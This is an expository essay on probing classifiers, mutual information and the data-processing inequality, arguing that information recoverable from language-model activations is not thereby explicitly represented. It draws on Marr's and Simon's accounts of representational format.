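# Information and format: why recoverable information does not make a representation explicit

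## Decoding, probes and the question of what is explicit

Decoding is the practice of predicting a property of a stimulus, a text or a situation from the activity inside the system that is processing it. Neuroscientists decode from brain recordings, while machine-learning researchers decode from the activations of artificial neural networks and call the decoder a probe. When the prediction succeeds, researchers in both fields commonly report that the brain area or the network "represents" the property, often "explicitly". "Explicitly" has no settled definition, but it roughly means that the information is in a form that needs little or no further processing before something else can use it.

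Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models have internal states about their own situation, such as whether they are being tested, how capable they are and what kind of reader they are writing for. To study the last of these, which they call audience expertise, they gave exam questions to Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model. Some prompts began with an instruction to explain to a PhD researcher in technical terms, others to a five-year-old in simple words. A probe identified the kind of prompt from layer 18's activations alone 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues used only linear probes, the simplest kind, to test whether the states are "explicitly represented" or need nonlinear extraction, and they concluded that the models contain genuine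 representations of these states.

### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a model of this size. Each layer in turn uses a token's vector and information from the tokens before it to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the vector. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final layer's output vector. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights, the numbers that define the computation, stay fixed after training. Researchers call an activation vector a representation of the input in a weak sense, meaning an internal state considered as carrying information about something.

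Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the standard procedure for training a probe. A researcher takes a trained model and freezes it, so that training the probe doesn't alter it. The researcher then chooses a layer and runs examples through the model, each labelled with the value of the target variable (the property to decode). For audience expertise, Li and colleagues built 400 labelled prompts in 200 pairs and recorded the activation vector of each prompt's last token at every layer. They then trained a separate probe on each layer's vectors.

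For a target variable with two values, a linear probe has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights with one entry per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe multiplies, adds and compares the sum with a threshold, and it can do nothing else. If one pictures each activation vector as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, the probe places a flat boundary between the two classes of points.

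A small nonlinear probe, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes several weighted sums of the activations, applies a nonlinear function to each (for instance, setting negative values to zero), and then takes a weighted sum of the results. If the target variable is true when exactly one of two activations is high, an MLP with two intermediate sums can classify all four combinations correctly, but a single weighted sum with a threshold cannot. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations to test how a language model encodes spatial information. It treats a high score for the linear probe as a sign of linear encoding, and a much higher score for the nonlinear probe than for the linear one as a sign of nonlinear encoding.

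A linear probe with several thousand weights and only a few hundred training examples can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Fitting the training labels therefore proves very little, so researchers score the probe on examples it was not trained on. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of their prompts and tested on the other 20%, which left 80 test prompts for each variable.

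The definition of a new example also matters. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how vision-language models judge hazards on construction sites, uses 710 images in 355 matched pairs. The researchers split the images into five groups and kept both images of each pair in the same group, so that each probe was tested only on scenes it had not been trained on. If they had split the images at random, a probe might have scored well by relying on features specific to a scene in its training set.

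Accuracy above chance on such a test shows that the activations vary with the target variable and that this relationship holds for new examples of the same sort. Guessing on 80 prompts would yield 40 correct answers, give or take four or five. The 83% for audience expertise corresponds to about 66, too many to attribute to luck, although this is the result for the best of 40 layers, and choosing the best layer inflates the figure somewhat. In Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, the best layer reached 55%, or 44 out of 80, which is within the range expected from guessing.

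The test does not show what the dependence consists of. The two kinds of prompt in the audience experiment differ in wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of particular words, without using anything one would call a model of the reader. The results for another variable, computational effort, make this worry concrete. This variable contrasts an instruction to answer immediately with an instruction to take time and show all reasoning, and in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a linear probe for it was already perfect at the output of the first layer. To address the concern about shortcuts, Li and colleagues applied their probes, without retraining, to a different set of factual questions, where mean accuracy was 81%. This is evidence that the probes do not depend on the content of the original questions, but it would be evidence against dependence on the wording of the instructions only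 if the instructions had changed too.

A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. Some researchers compare the score with the result of always guessing the most common label, and others with a probe on simpler representations or on the same network with random, untrained weights. The comparisons with untrained networks show that a probe can decode a good deal from a network that has learned nothing. Other researchers use a higher standard, either human performance or the performance of a model trained specifically for the task.

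A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the probe may have been too weak to find the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

### Four claims in one word

Researchers nonetheless increasingly train a linear probe and declare the variable "represented" when the fit is good, according to Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Belinkov found that authors had taken a probe's success to indicate the quality of a representation, or the readability or extractability of its information, often without defining these terms.

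Within a few lines, a discussion can move from what a classifier can decode to what the model does. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which a linear classifier, working from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The discussion concludes that information about truth is present there in a form that a linear classifier can separate, which stays close to the result. It also concludes that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" by that stage of processing. This is a claim about what the model does, and the classifier's accuracy is not enough to establish it.

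In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that people may mean when they say that a system represents X.

The weakest claim is that an internal state carries information about X, which requires only that the state depend statistically on X. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the network's input.

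A stronger claim is that the information is useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A state that carries detailed information about the texture of the walls is not useful for this task, because the texture does not help the rat find its way. The state becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. Usefulness therefore depends on the task, and an experimenter who picks a target variable has already made an assumption about the task.

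A further claim is that the information is in a usable format, one that later stages of the system could process. Information can be useful without being in such a format. The signals leaving the retina contain very useful information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting the object's identity takes a great deal of further processing. Conversely, wall texture might be easy to decode from the rat's brain but irrelevant to the maze.

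Finally, one may mean that the system uses the state, so that the state causally affects later processing or behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe an experiment in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall drift. The subject's nervous system has states that carry information about the movement of many single dots and clusters. All of this information is potentially relevant, but perhaps only some of the states contribute to the judgement. We can also know that a system uses a state without knowing the state's format. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey, but they still debate the format and content of what it encodes.

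The audience experiment shows that a single study can support the four claims to different degrees. The information is present at layer 18, and it is useful because a good answer for a child differs from a good answer for a specialist. A linear probe can extract it, which is the evidence that its format is usable.

Li and colleagues separately tested whether the model uses what the probe decodes. While the model was writing, they added the probe's weight vector to the activations, or subtracted it, and scored the change in the answers. For audience expertise the score moved by less than 0.05, and they required 0.10 to call a variable steerable. They describe the state as "read-only", meaning that it is encoded but not acted upon. This may be too strong, because the steering result is evidence only against use of the particular direction that the probe found. They also report that their prompt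 framings measurably shifted the models' output, so information about the reader may well influence the answers along some other direction or through another layer.

To call a representation explicit is to make a claim about its format. Baker and colleagues stress that a linear decoding analysis can show that information is usable, but not that the system uses it. The analysis also does more than detect information, because the experimenter restricts the decoder based on an assumption about which formats the rest of the system could handle. Much of the trouble with the word "represents" arises because researchers leave that assumption unstated. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues found that some researchers think of representation in terms of causal use but publish claims about usability, while others think in terms of usability but publish claims about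 information. Nobody reported using a stronger notion in their publications than in their own thinking.

### Why the question arises for consciousness

The interpretation of a successful probe matters most when researchers use a decoded variable as evidence about a mind. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed 14 "indicator properties" drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They consider a system more likely to be conscious if it has more of these properties, and they judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later article by Butlin, Long and colleagues, likewise proposes that indicators should inform how confident one is that a particular AI system is conscious.

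Several indicators of consciousness concern what a system represents, including its own states. One, from higher-order theories, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another, from attention schema theory, is a predictive model that represents the current state of the system's attention and enables control over it. Because the model must enable control, this indicator is partly about how a representation is used. A further indicator, "sparse and smooth coding", is directly about format.

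*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) grades the evidence for various mental capacities in language models and rates the representational evidence for self-knowledge as sparse. Its examples are "truthfulness directions", which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. For consciousness, it finds hardly any representational evidence and points to assessments of architectures against the indicators. A successful probe for a self-related variable is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence available, which makes it tempting to count it towards an indicator.

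The experiments on Qwen show why one should hesitate. A linear probe decoded another of their variables, self-assessed capability, from Qwen3-14B with 80% accuracy. But the label records whether the prompt told the model that it was a mathematical expert or a small model that often makes mistakes, so the activations reflect what the prompt asserted. Metacognitive monitoring would require them to track how reliable the model's internal states are, which this experiment did not vary.

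*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It acknowledges that metacognitive representations are hard to demonstrate directly and relies on indirect evidence instead. The experimenter injects a concept into a model's activations and asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. If the model answers yes, and answers no when nothing was injected, it must have registered something about its own state beyond the concept itself.

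Finding a representation that meets all four of Baker and colleagues' conditions would not settle whether a system is conscious. They point to blindsight, in which patients' visual representations can shape behaviour without being conscious. Theories that explain consciousness in terms of representation therefore have to add something. But no one can assess the indicators that mention representations until it is clear what counts as a representation.

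If a probe succeeds on properly held-out examples and beats sensible baselines, the activations at layer 18 carry information about the intended reader. The prompt already carried that information in plain English before the first layer processed it, and no layer can contain more information about which instruction the prompt held than the prompt itself does. What, then, does a successful probe show beyond the presence of the information?

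## The data-processing inequality and why recoverability proves too little

The limit on what a layer can contain follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let $T$ be the target variable, such as the intended reader in Li and colleagues' experiment. Its entropy is

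$$H(T) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible values of $T$ and $p(t)$ is the probability of each. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, motivates the formula by treating $\log_2 (1/p)$ as the amount one learns when an event of probability $p$ occurs. Rare events teach a lot and certain events teach nothing. Entropy is the average of this amount, so it measures how uncertain $T$ is before one observes it. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that can take only one value has an entropy of 0.

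Now let $R$ be a layer's activation vector. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains after one learns $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

It is zero when $T$ and $R$ are independent, and it equals $H(T)$ when $R$ determines $T$.

The probe for audience expertise is 83% accurate. If its errors were equally common for both instructions, its guess would carry about 0.34 bits of the prompt's one bit of information about the instruction, leaving about 0.66 bits of uncertainty.

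The definition of mutual information involves only probabilities. $R$ determines $T$ whenever no value of $R$ occurs with two different values of $T$, whether working out $T$ from $R$ takes a single addition or an infeasibly long search. Mutual information is therefore the information available to a reader with no computational limits.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $X$ be the network's input. The inequality applies when $R$ depends on $T$ only through $X$, so that someone who already knows $X$ learns nothing more about $T$ from $R$. In symbols, $I(T;R \mid X) = 0$. A network with fixed weights meets this condition because it computes $R$ from $X$ and nothing else. Random noise in the computation makes no difference, provided that the noise is independent of $T$. Under this condition,

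$$I(T;R) \le I(T;X).$$

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the chain rule, by which the information that two variables jointly carry about $T$ equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. One can apply the rule in either order:

$$I(T;X,R) = I(T;X) + I(T;R \mid X) = I(T;R) + I(T;X \mid R)$$

Since $I(T;R \mid X)$ is zero, this leaves

$$I(T;X) = I(T;R) + I(T;X \mid R).$$

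Mutual information is never negative, so $I(T;R)$ cannot exceed $I(T;X)$. The same proof works for any two layers if the network computes the later one entirely from the earlier one.

The term $I(T;X \mid R)$ is the exact amount of information about $T$ that the layer loses. It measures what the input would add for someone who already knew the activations. The two sides of the inequality are equal when this term is zero. It is always zero if the layer maps different inputs to different activations, because the activations then determine the input. A layer can also merge inputs without losing information about $T$, as long as the merged inputs all imply the same thing about $T$.

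For example, let $X$ be a pair of fair, independent bits, and let $T$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. One layer relabels the pair by replacing the first bit with the exclusive-or and keeping the second bit. Another layer keeps only the first bit.

| Input pair $X$ | Target $T$ | Relabelled pair | First bit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
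| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 01 | 1 |

The input has an entropy of 2 bits and the target has an entropy of 1 bit. Each input pair determines the target, so $I(T;X) = 1$ bit. The four relabelled pairs are all different, so the relabelling layer also carries 1 bit about $T$. The layer that keeps only the first bit carries 0 bits about $T$. If the first bit is 0, $T$ equals the second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $T$ is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the first bit is 1. The loss term for this layer is 1 bit, because the full input still determines $T$ when the first bit alone does not.

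A layer that output only $T$ would merge 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. It would discard half of the input's entropy and still carry 1 bit about $T$.

You can read $T$ directly off the first digit of the relabelled pair, but with the original pair you have to compare two digits. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

### From the inequality to explicitness

The argument against treating recoverable information as explicit has two premises and a conclusion:

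1. If some function recovers a target variable from a layer, then some function recovers it from the raw input.
2. The raw input does not explicitly represent everything that some function can recover from it.
3. Therefore, the fact that a target variable is recoverable from a state is not sufficient for that state to represent it explicitly.

When decoding is perfect, the first premise can be proved without information theory. If the network computes $R = f(X)$ and a decoder computes $T = d(R)$, then $d(f(X))$ recovers $T$ from the input, using the network up to the layer that produces $R$ followed by the probe. For example, the first 18 layers of Qwen3-14B followed by Li and colleagues' linear probe identify the intended audience from raw text as accurately as the probe does. The inequality extends this point to partial information and to every possible decoder.

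Premise 2 alone refutes the general rule that whatever is recoverable is explicit. The inequality shows how widely the rule fails. Any information a probe can recover from a layer can also be recovered from the input, so recoverability alone cannot show that the layer makes the information more explicit than the input does.

Premise 2 is a claim about what "explicit" means, and it rests on examples because no theorem can establish it. Someone might object that a rule about representations should apply only to internal states, and that raw input is not an internal state. The retina is a good test case because this objection doesn't apply to it, since the activity of its neurons is as internal to the nervous system as that of the cortex.

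*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes what happens between the retina and the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A person can recognise a car within about a fifth of a second at almost any position, distance and angle, in varied lighting and against varied backgrounds. Each view produces an entirely different pattern of activity across the retina. If each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, all the views of one car form a curved surface, and the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball, so no flat boundary separates the cars from everything else. In the inferior temporal cortex, the surfaces are flatter and further apart, so a linear decoder can separate them.

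The cortex gets its information about the particular car through the eye, so the retina's activity must carry at least as much information about it. DiCarlo and colleagues state that the visual system cannot create information along the way and instead reformats it so that object identity becomes "more explicit". Premise 2 requires only that the retina does not explicitly represent cars, and most people who use the word "explicit" would agree with that.

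One could still say without contradiction that the retina explicitly represents cars, but "explicit" would then mean only "present", and it would no longer be a discovery that the inferior temporal cortex explicitly represents objects.

Cryptography gives an even more extreme example. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. Let $T$ be whether a long sequence came from such a generator or from true coin flips. With unlimited time, one could try every seed and almost always find the answer, so the sequence carries nearly 1 bit about $T$. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing. It would therefore be very odd to say that the sequence makes its origin explicit.

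### Language models and the whole prompt

The inequality allows a layer to carry much less information than the input, but there is good evidence that the layers of language models carry nearly all of the input's information.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a result of this kind for BERT, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector reflecting its context. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinary. On this assumption one can invert BERT. If $S$ is the sentence and $T$ is some syntactic property, such as a word's part of speech, applying the inequality twice gives

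$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence does. In the section "You Know Nothing, BERT", Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in the vectors makes no sense, because we already know the answer.

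Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far a probe's results can depart from mutual information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. A BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so its true mutual information with the part of speech must be at least as high as the fastText vector's. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training probes on finite data, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

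Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later argued that the theorem concerns the wrong quantity, because mutual information assumes the true probabilities are known, whereas a probe has to learn them from examples. They proved that processing can increase the information that a learner with limited data can extract. The theorem still holds, but it does not describe what researchers gain from using BERT.

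*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves, rather than assumes, that the kind of model behind today's chatbots is injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different activations. The proof concerns the final vector at the last token of the prompt and treats weights and activations as exact real numbers.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a transformer, the architecture of these models, make this function real-analytic, which means it is very smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that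 separates the prompts. If the prompts first differ at an earlier token, for example, they set an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to copy that token's identity to the last position. Randomly chosen weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once.

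A separate step extends the result to trained models. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights smoothly at each update. Except at exceptional points, an update cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so after any finite number of updates, the probability that the weights merge two prompts is still zero.

The result holds even before training begins, which matters for interpreting probes. With probability one, a network with random weights maps different prompts to different vectors, so its activations carry all the information that the prompt carries about the intended reader, the grammar or anything else. If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the reason cannot be that training added the information.

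Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion, and found no collisions. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. These tests cover too few of the possible prompts to prove that no collisions exist, but they show that the theorem's idealisations are harmless for ordinary text.

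For example, an algorithm called SIPIT reconstructs the prompt from the activations, working from left to right. Given the tokens it has already recovered, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each, and keeps the candidate that reproduces the observed vector. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly in their most thorough setting. When they ran the published version of SIPIT on similar prompts, it recovered all of them.

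SIPIT is a decoder, but it contains a full copy of the model and reruns it for each guess. Its success shows that the exact wording of a prompt is recoverable from the activations, but gives no reason to think that a later layer, which performs one fixed computation, could extract that wording.

### Truth and a model's own confidence

Some target variables seem to be absent from the input. For example, whether a sentence about a river's length is true depends on the river, so a network that has learned geography might seem to add information that the sentence lacks.

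In a probing experiment, however, each sentence determines its label, so $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and $I(T;X) = H(T)$. If half of the sentences are true, the raw text carries one full bit of information about the label. This means only that a lookup table from sentences to labels exists, whether or not anyone could write it. The linear classifier that separated true from false statements at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B therefore detected information that was already in the text.

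The weights do contribute knowledge in a sense, but mutual information can express this only if the facts and the weights vary. Suppose there were many possible worlds with different rivers, and a network trained in each. The same sentence would be true in some worlds and false in others, so the sentence alone would no longer determine $T$, though the sentence and the weights $W$ together might. The inequality would then be $I(T;R) \le I(T;X,W)$, and a layer could carry more information about $T$ than the sentence does. An experiment on one network in one world holds $W$ constant, so mutual information does not measure what the network has learned.

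Suppose $T$ is whether the model will be confident, meaning that it will give its most likely next token a probability above 90%. Once the weights are fixed, the prompt determines this too. The text of a question therefore carries complete information about how confident Qwen3-14B will be in its next token, and about how confident any other model with fixed weights will be, including models nobody has built yet. No one would conclude that the question represents all these models' confidence. So the fact that a model's confidence can be recovered from its activations is not by itself evidence of metacognitive monitoring.

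A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the prompt may not determine whether the finished answer will be correct. Later activations can carry information about these draws, which the prompt did not contain. But each drawn token becomes part of the text that the model processes next, so the inequality applies again if $X$ is all the text so far.

### Where information is lost

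Real systems differ from the idealised ones in the proofs in ways that reduce the information in later layers. This weakens the further claim that language models keep all the information in their input, but not the argument about explicitness, which depends only on the inequality.

The proof that transformers are injective treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token can add almost 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Most of these prompts are gibberish. English text contains only about 1.34 bits per letter, according to Scarlett, so the texts that people write could still all have different vectors.

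von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested the effect of precision on Llama and Qwen models. With activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits, he found no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit weights, but the two results are compatible: rounding the weights changes the function that the model computes, whereas rounding the activations directly merges vectors that were close together. Von Strauss also notes that the proof about training does not cover some common practices, such as capping the size of gradients and performing updates at low precision.

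Noise is a greater problem in brains than in computers. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that noise can make information loss unavoidable. If a channel flips each bit with 10% probability, at most 64% of the information about any earlier variable survives. Neurons are noisy, so the cortex almost certainly has less information about an image than the retina does. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates.

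Other networks discard information by design. Image classifiers often average over regions of the picture, and researchers who tried to reconstruct images from the last layers of these networks found that many details were missing.

Researchers also often probe the vector at a single token position rather than the whole layer. In a chatbot-style model, each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the third token's vector cannot carry information about the tenth token beyond what the first three tokens imply. Only the last vector depends on the whole prompt. The theorem implies that one could in principle recover the prompt from that vector alone, but SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the last vector to future work.

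Information at a single position can increase with depth. In "love is blind", the vector for "love" that enters BERT's first layer reflects only that word and its position. Later layers add information from the other words, which helps to establish that "love" is the subject. This does not violate the inequality, because the network computes the later vector from the whole earlier layer. The audience experiment therefore shows a little more than the presence of information somewhere in the layer, since Li and colleagues probed the last token. If both kinds of prompt end with the same token, the vector that enters the first layer at that position contains no information about the instruction, so the network must have carried that information there. However, the injectivity theorem implies that an untrained network would do this too.

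### What absence rules out

A state that carries no information about $T$ does not represent $T$, explicitly or otherwise, and nothing the system computes from that state alone can depend on $T$. For example, the layer that keeps only the first of two bits cannot represent their exclusive-or under any definition.

The data-processing inequality rules out some claims about what a model represents. Suppose an evaluator gives a model exactly the text a real user once sent, and nothing else about the situation differs. The input then contains no information about whether this is a test, so no layer can represent whether it is. At most, the model can represent how much the text resembles a test.

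The inequality can also show, without a probe, that information is present. If a model's answers vary with $T$, and the model computes them from a given layer, the whole layer must carry at least as much information about $T$ as the answers do. Li and colleagues' instructions affected the models' output, so every whole layer must have carried some information about the instructions.

### Linear probes improve with depth

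The tension between the inequality and probing results has existed since the method was introduced. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers "probes" and started by observing that a network never adds information as it processes an image. They illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone who needed to escape the lion.

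They then trained linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Part of this improvement may come from their method, because they averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image to keep the probes small. If they did the same to the input, its probe received only three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue. Averages from a later layer can contain information that averages from an earlier one lack.

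Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain how a probe's score can rise while information falls. A probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a linear probe's estimate can grow as the classes become easier to separate. In a 24-layer speech model, their linear probes for spoken words did best in the middle layers. When they used all the remaining layers as a trainable probe, the estimates were higher throughout, which indicates that the earlier layers already contained the information about the words.

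Alain and Bengio's cleanest example, which required no averaging, is a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, a linear probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. The biggest improvement came at the first step that replaces every negative number with zero, an operation that can destroy information but cannot add it.

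## Explicitness as a matter of format

The original pair of bits and the relabelled pair carry the same information about the exclusive-or of the original bits, but only the relabelled pair gives it in a single digit. This is usually called a difference in format. A format maps contents onto states and determines which operations a reader needs to recover the contents. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about which formats make information explicit and whether the answer depends on the reader.

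### Thirty-seven in two notations

David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, gave the standard example in 1982. The decimal numeral 37 and the binary numeral 100101 name the same number, but the decimal numeral breaks it into three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral breaks it into 32, 4 and 1. Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. This definition is stronger than one that counts any internal state that carries information as a representation. For Marr, the representation is the whole notation, and 37 is a description of one number in that notation.

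Marr pointed out that in decimal it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, while in binary the reverse is true. Every notation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which may be quite hard to recover.

Divisibility by ten gives a sharper contrast between decimal and binary. In decimal, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by ten. In binary, a reader needs every digit to confirm that it is, because changing any one digit would add or subtract a power of two, which is never a multiple of ten, and the result would no longer be divisible.

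| Question | Decimal numeral | Binary numeral |
|---|---|---|
| Is it odd? | See whether the last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | See whether the last digit is 1 |
| Is it divisible by ten? | See whether the last digit is 0 | Go through all the digits, keeping a running remainder |
| Is it a power of ten? | Look for a 1 followed only by 0s | Divide by ten repeatedly |
| Is it a power of two? | Divide by two repeatedly | Look for a 1 followed only by 0s |

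Each numeral determines the number and therefore the answer to all four questions, so the mutual information is the same in both columns. The notations differ only in how much work it takes to get an answer, and that difference depends on the question. Neither notation is more explicit overall, so a researcher who calls one layer of a network "more explicit" than another has to say what it is more explicit about.

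Engineers face the same trade-off. People enter numbers in decimal and want the results in decimal, but electronic circuits work better in binary. Marr noted that most general-purpose computers converted the input to binary and the results back to decimal, while pocket calculators generally computed directly in decimal, using less efficient circuits.

### Equal information, unequal work

*On the Forms of Mental Representation*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, names two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if one can construct each from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if extracting the same information from each takes about the same amount of computation.

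Simon's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line dividing it into two squares and another running diagonally from corner to corner. The problem is to determine whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle. Someone who has these facts as sentences could prove from the axioms of geometry that they do. Someone who has the coordinates of the points could solve a pair of equations, and someone who has a drawing could look. All three representations are informationally equivalent, but for a person the drawing takes by far the least work. A computer program with no routines for processing images would do better with the coordinates.

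Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, included this dependence in their definition of a representation, which consists of data structures and the programs that operate on them. Suppose a geometry problem states that a line crosses two parallel lines. The crossing creates eight angles that the sentence does not mention, and a proof may depend on knowing which pairs of them are alternate interior angles. In a diagram, a reader can pick these out at once, because whoever drew it has already made part of the inference and recorded the result.

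A diagram helps only readers who have suitable procedures for using it. Physics professors complain that students don't appreciate diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that students who haven't learned to draw physical conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless. They also note that people who read Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English fluently in Roman letters have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, although they know the language and both alphabets, and the transcription is nearly one-to-one.

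Two representations are computationally equivalent only if any inference a reader can draw "easily" and "quickly" from one can be drawn as easily and quickly from the other. Larkin and Simon concede that these terms are imprecise, since ease and speed depend on which operations the reader can perform and how fast.

### Implicit as implied

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed definitions of "explicit" and "implicit" in 1983. His definition of explicit representation, quoted in Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), requires a physically structured object, such as a formula, in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must have an interpretation, and the system must have some mechanism for reading it. For Dennett, a system represents information implicitly if that information follows logically from what the system represents explicitly.

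If a system implicitly represents everything that its stored contents imply, then "implicit" excludes almost nothing, much as "represented" excludes almost nothing if it covers everything recoverable. A system that stores Euclid's axioms would implicitly represent every theorem that follows from them, including theorems no one will ever prove. Given the rules of arithmetic, a system that stores the numeral 37 would implicitly represent that the number is prime, that its cube is 50,653, and infinitely many other facts. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a system that stored two conflicting departure times for a train would implicitly represent every statement.

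Both notions fail because they ignore limits on computation. Information counts as "recoverable" however complex the function needed to extract it, and as "implied" however many steps are needed to derive it. But a real system can act only on the consequences it actually derives. For example, standard versions of Prolog, a logic programming language, can run forever without reaching a conclusion that their stored facts imply, because they follow one line of reasoning to its end before trying another.

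A system can also have information that its stored sentences neither state nor imply. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Once the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, and that information lies in the point it has reached.

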